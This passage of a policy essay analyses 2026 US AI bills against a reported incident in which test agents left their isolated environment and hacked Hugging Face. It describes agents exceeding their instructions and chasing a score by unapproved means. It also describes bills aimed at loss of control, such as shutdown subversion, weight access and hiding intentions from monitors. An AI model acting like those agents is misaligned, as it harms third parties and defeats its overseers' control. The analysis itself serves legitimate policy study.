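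The evidence is weaker for the view's larger claims. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so the attack is less surprising than it would be from agents given ordinary office work. METR's finding about motive also suggests that the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, a good score, by means that nobody had approved. This fits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, because knowing how the scorer works helps with almost any test. But it doesn't suggest that the agents had long-term goals of their own or were trying to gain power over people.

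People who think safety depends on the setting in which a model runs can cite the same events as evidence. OpenAI's isolation failed, and Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly. If the barriers had worked, the models' tendencies would have done no harm outside the laboratory. The agents ran on only two models, yet roughly 500 of them did not join the attack, so whether a copy took part must have depended partly on its circumstances. Testing one copy alone would have revealed little about what hundreds would do with a shared message board. This supports Drexler's view that risk depends on how AI services are arranged.

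Each view explains part of what happened, because it took both a model with a tendency to exceed its instructions and a gap in the barrier. The barrier is easier for legislators to regulate, because inspectors can already check a network connection, while tests of a model's propensities are still hard to build and interpret.

The break-ins also complicate the case for testing before release, because the harm happened during a safety test. A law that only required more tests could lead to more such incidents. A testing law would also need to regulate how developers run the tests, including how many agents they run together and what those agents can access.

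Few existing legal duties applied. California's SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, but the state reads the law as not requiring the company to report the attack. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers internal tests. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 doesn't require incident reports. Computer-crime law generally punishes people who break in deliberately, and no person had done so.

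### Two bills drafted before the attack became public

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on AI on 4 June (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They later split it into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The bill with safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

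Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* links the bill to OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. But the printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack therefore can't explain the Kill Switch bill's contents, and can explain only late changes to the FRONTIER Act. It may have won both bills more attention and support.

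### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when releasing it and report serious incidents to the government. Heavier duties depend on the size of the company over the previous three years:

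- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also hire a government-licensed verifier.

The FRONTIER Act therefore combines a model-level trigger with the kind of spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended. But a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so the bill has the same gap as California's law for well-funded laboratories with no revenue. Officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending as technology changes, but not lower them.

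The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including its reference to a model evading the control of its developer or user. It adds help with cyber weapons, which partly covers attacks that SB 53 omits because a criminal directs them step by step. The bill would also require developers to report "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that it had not lost control of agents it later stopped.

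The independent verifiers are the bill's most original feature. An auditor under the Illinois law checks whether a company kept its own promises. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also judge, at least every six months, whether the company's precautions are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally. The government would license the verifiers rather than the models, and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected.

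"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This standard favors developers, who can promise very large benefits, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the size of the benefits or the risk. The bill sets no direct fine for ignoring a verifier's recommendations, although regulations could make some of them compulsory.

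The registration duty resembles a licence because a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials could not reject a company because its model is dangerous. To stop a dangerous model, the Secretary of Commerce would use an emergency order, which could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, with a hearing inside the department but almost no access to the courts. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

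An emergency order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, which addresses distillation more directly than any compute threshold has. But the risk must reach the level of casualties or damage set in California's law, so the Secretary probably couldn't have used this power against the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

These orders would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. The rule seems well suited to preventing a repeat of the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, but an administration could probably avoid it by giving another reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from China.

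### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's concerns in proposing his bill are close to Omohundro's. He warned that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or "even resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a system subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A system hiding its capabilities, actions or "intention" from a monitor would also be a reportable incident. These clauses are the clearest sign of the agent-centred view in the two July bills, because legislators who feared only criminals would not have written them.

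The definition is also narrower than the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill, which could cover any departure from instructions. Lieu and Moran's definition lists such departures only in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings.

The bill would require companies to be able to stop their systems from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts, including for breaking the law, so it would also help against criminals. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act earlier, when harm is imminent, but only if the harm is much more severe.

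The Kill Switch bill might not have applied to the July attack. It covers incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place inside one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so that exception could still apply.

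The bill may also not cover models before release, although its sponsors borrowed the agent-centred account of what can go wrong. A company is covered if it runs a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offers it to outsiders, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. If officials applied these conditions to each system separately, an unreleased model would not meet them, because it has no customers or revenue.

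Lieu linked the bill to the break-ins on 6 August, when he said that Congress needed to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He or his colleagues could remove much of the doubt by amending the bill so that the exception for structured testing doesn't apply when an agent affects somebody outside the test.

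### The September bills

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents it as a response to a growing number of incidents with rogue agents. Despite its title, the bill is mostly ordinary network security. NIST would write standards to help organisations list the AI agents on their systems, verify who built them, monitor what they do and withdraw their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The standards would be guidance for everyone else.

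Palo Alto Networks, a security company, supports the bill and calls it the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act" in its statement. This older or alternative name describes the contents better, and the sponsors may have chosen "rogue" to suit the news. The bill applies to the organisation where an agent operates, so it comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Its standards might help a company like Hugging Face notice an intruding agent, but they would do little to make the developer that launched the agent more careful, unless that developer sold to the government.

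The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than the other three. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, the Associated Press reported. The approval requirement would be a licence of the kind that Altman proposed and Congress declined to create in 2023.

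*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. The second definition resembles the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, but it concerns what a system could do rather than what it tends to do. A system that could overthrow a government is dangerous whether it acts on its own or for a dictator, so people who fear only misuse could support this part of the ban.

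The first definition is harder to defend. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban meant for future systems might apply to one already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the agents of July 2026 would probably have qualified.

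Sanders asked whether people really want a machine that could "act independently of human control", which is almost word for word the agent-centred concern. Concentrated wealth is another of his themes, and his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* blames "AI oligarchs" for building machines that humans can't control. Some employees of AI companies support the bill for reasons closer to Bostrom's. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

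| Bill | What triggers it | Treatment of control | Government power | Likely effect on the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Loss of control is reportable, but has no definition | Can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent; no approval before release | A report within 72 hours, but probably no suspension |
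| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing and $500 million in yearly revenue | A system pursues an unintended goal outside testing | Can order a shutdown after an incident | Doubtful, because the agents were in a test |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | An organisation has AI agents on its network | Agents stay within approved limits, and people can revoke their access | Sets standards, binding only on federal agencies and contractors | Possibly earlier detection by the target |
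| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capabilities that match or exceed a person's, or could disempower humanity | A system could escape or overpower human control | Bans some systems and approves others before deployment | A pause on advanced development, if already in force |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. A victim like Hugging Face could then seek compensation in court without having to show that the agents had goals or that a catastrophe had been close. Liability would help less in the worst cases, where the damage exceeds what any company can pay.

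### Which rules the states could keep

The FRONTIER Act would also pre-empt some state regulation. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, control their own purchases and apply general laws such as those on privacy and civil rights. The federal government would therefore take charge of regulating the models, leaving their uses to the states. Colorado's law on consequential decisions would survive because it doesn't address catastrophic risk.

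Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The states would keep some influence, because their attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. California's cap applies per violation. The federal duty to report incidents would also be broader than California's.

The text is unclear about how far this pre-emption goes. The three areas do not obviously include a duty to be able to shut down a model, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous one, or protection for whistleblowers. Read literally, the bill would stop California from requiring an audit but might let it revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047, which industry disliked more than audits. A court might also have to decide whether a state obligation adopted in 2025 is "new".

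A separate, broader part of the June draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models, whatever the kind of risk. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said it would affect a California law on summaries of training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption of state law covers a narrower subject but has no expiry date.

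National companies have a fair case for a single standard, since they sell the same model in every state. But Congress might set the standard and then leave it alone, as it has much else in AI policy, while the states that acted first could no longer respond. By November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would let states keep experimenting but give up most of the uniformity that companies want in return for accepting federal rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

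### The White House accord

President Trump instead chose a voluntary agreement, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The agreement left open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing".

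The FRONTIER Act also uses outside auditors, so it has more in common with the accord than the political argument suggests. But under the bill, the government licenses the verifiers for the biggest companies, reads their full reports and can suspend a model in an emergency. The accord covers the whole company, which suits failures such as poor isolation, but nobody can enforce it, so a company that ignores its auditor faces embarrassment at most. It resembles the Seoul commitments, which companies made in 2024, before the break-ins.

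### After the midterm elections

None of the four bills had become law by early December 2026, and all will expire when the new Congress meets in January. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December as part of a combined package. Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch bill again. Sanders was still arguing for his ban in the Senate in the first week of December.

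The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so bills that Republican leaders had been slow to take up have a better chance of a vote. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. Still, the Associated Press found no clear agreement on the main elements of a law, or on whether it should override state rules.

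Voters' views on AI are less clear than the result suggests. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, and many people object to data centres because of electricity prices or the environment. In a more direct AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, though this could also reflect worry about jobs.

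Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, remains the main obstacle to the bills. In September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. In 2023, by contrast, critics of licensing suspected that the companies wanted regulation to keep competitors out. Neither suspicion settles whether the agents are dangerous. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

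Other opponents object to the timing or to the effect on competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said he hears the race with China used as the argument against safety rules. This objection applies more to a pause in one country than to a duty to report incidents, which takes a company little time. Sanders accepts that his ban would need Chinese cooperation and compares securing it to nuclear arms control. Liccardo wants American laboratories and universities to develop shared safety tests with their Chinese counterparts.

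In a legislative framework published in March, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for ways to fit their proposals to that list. The list does not include incident reporting or independent audits for frontier models.
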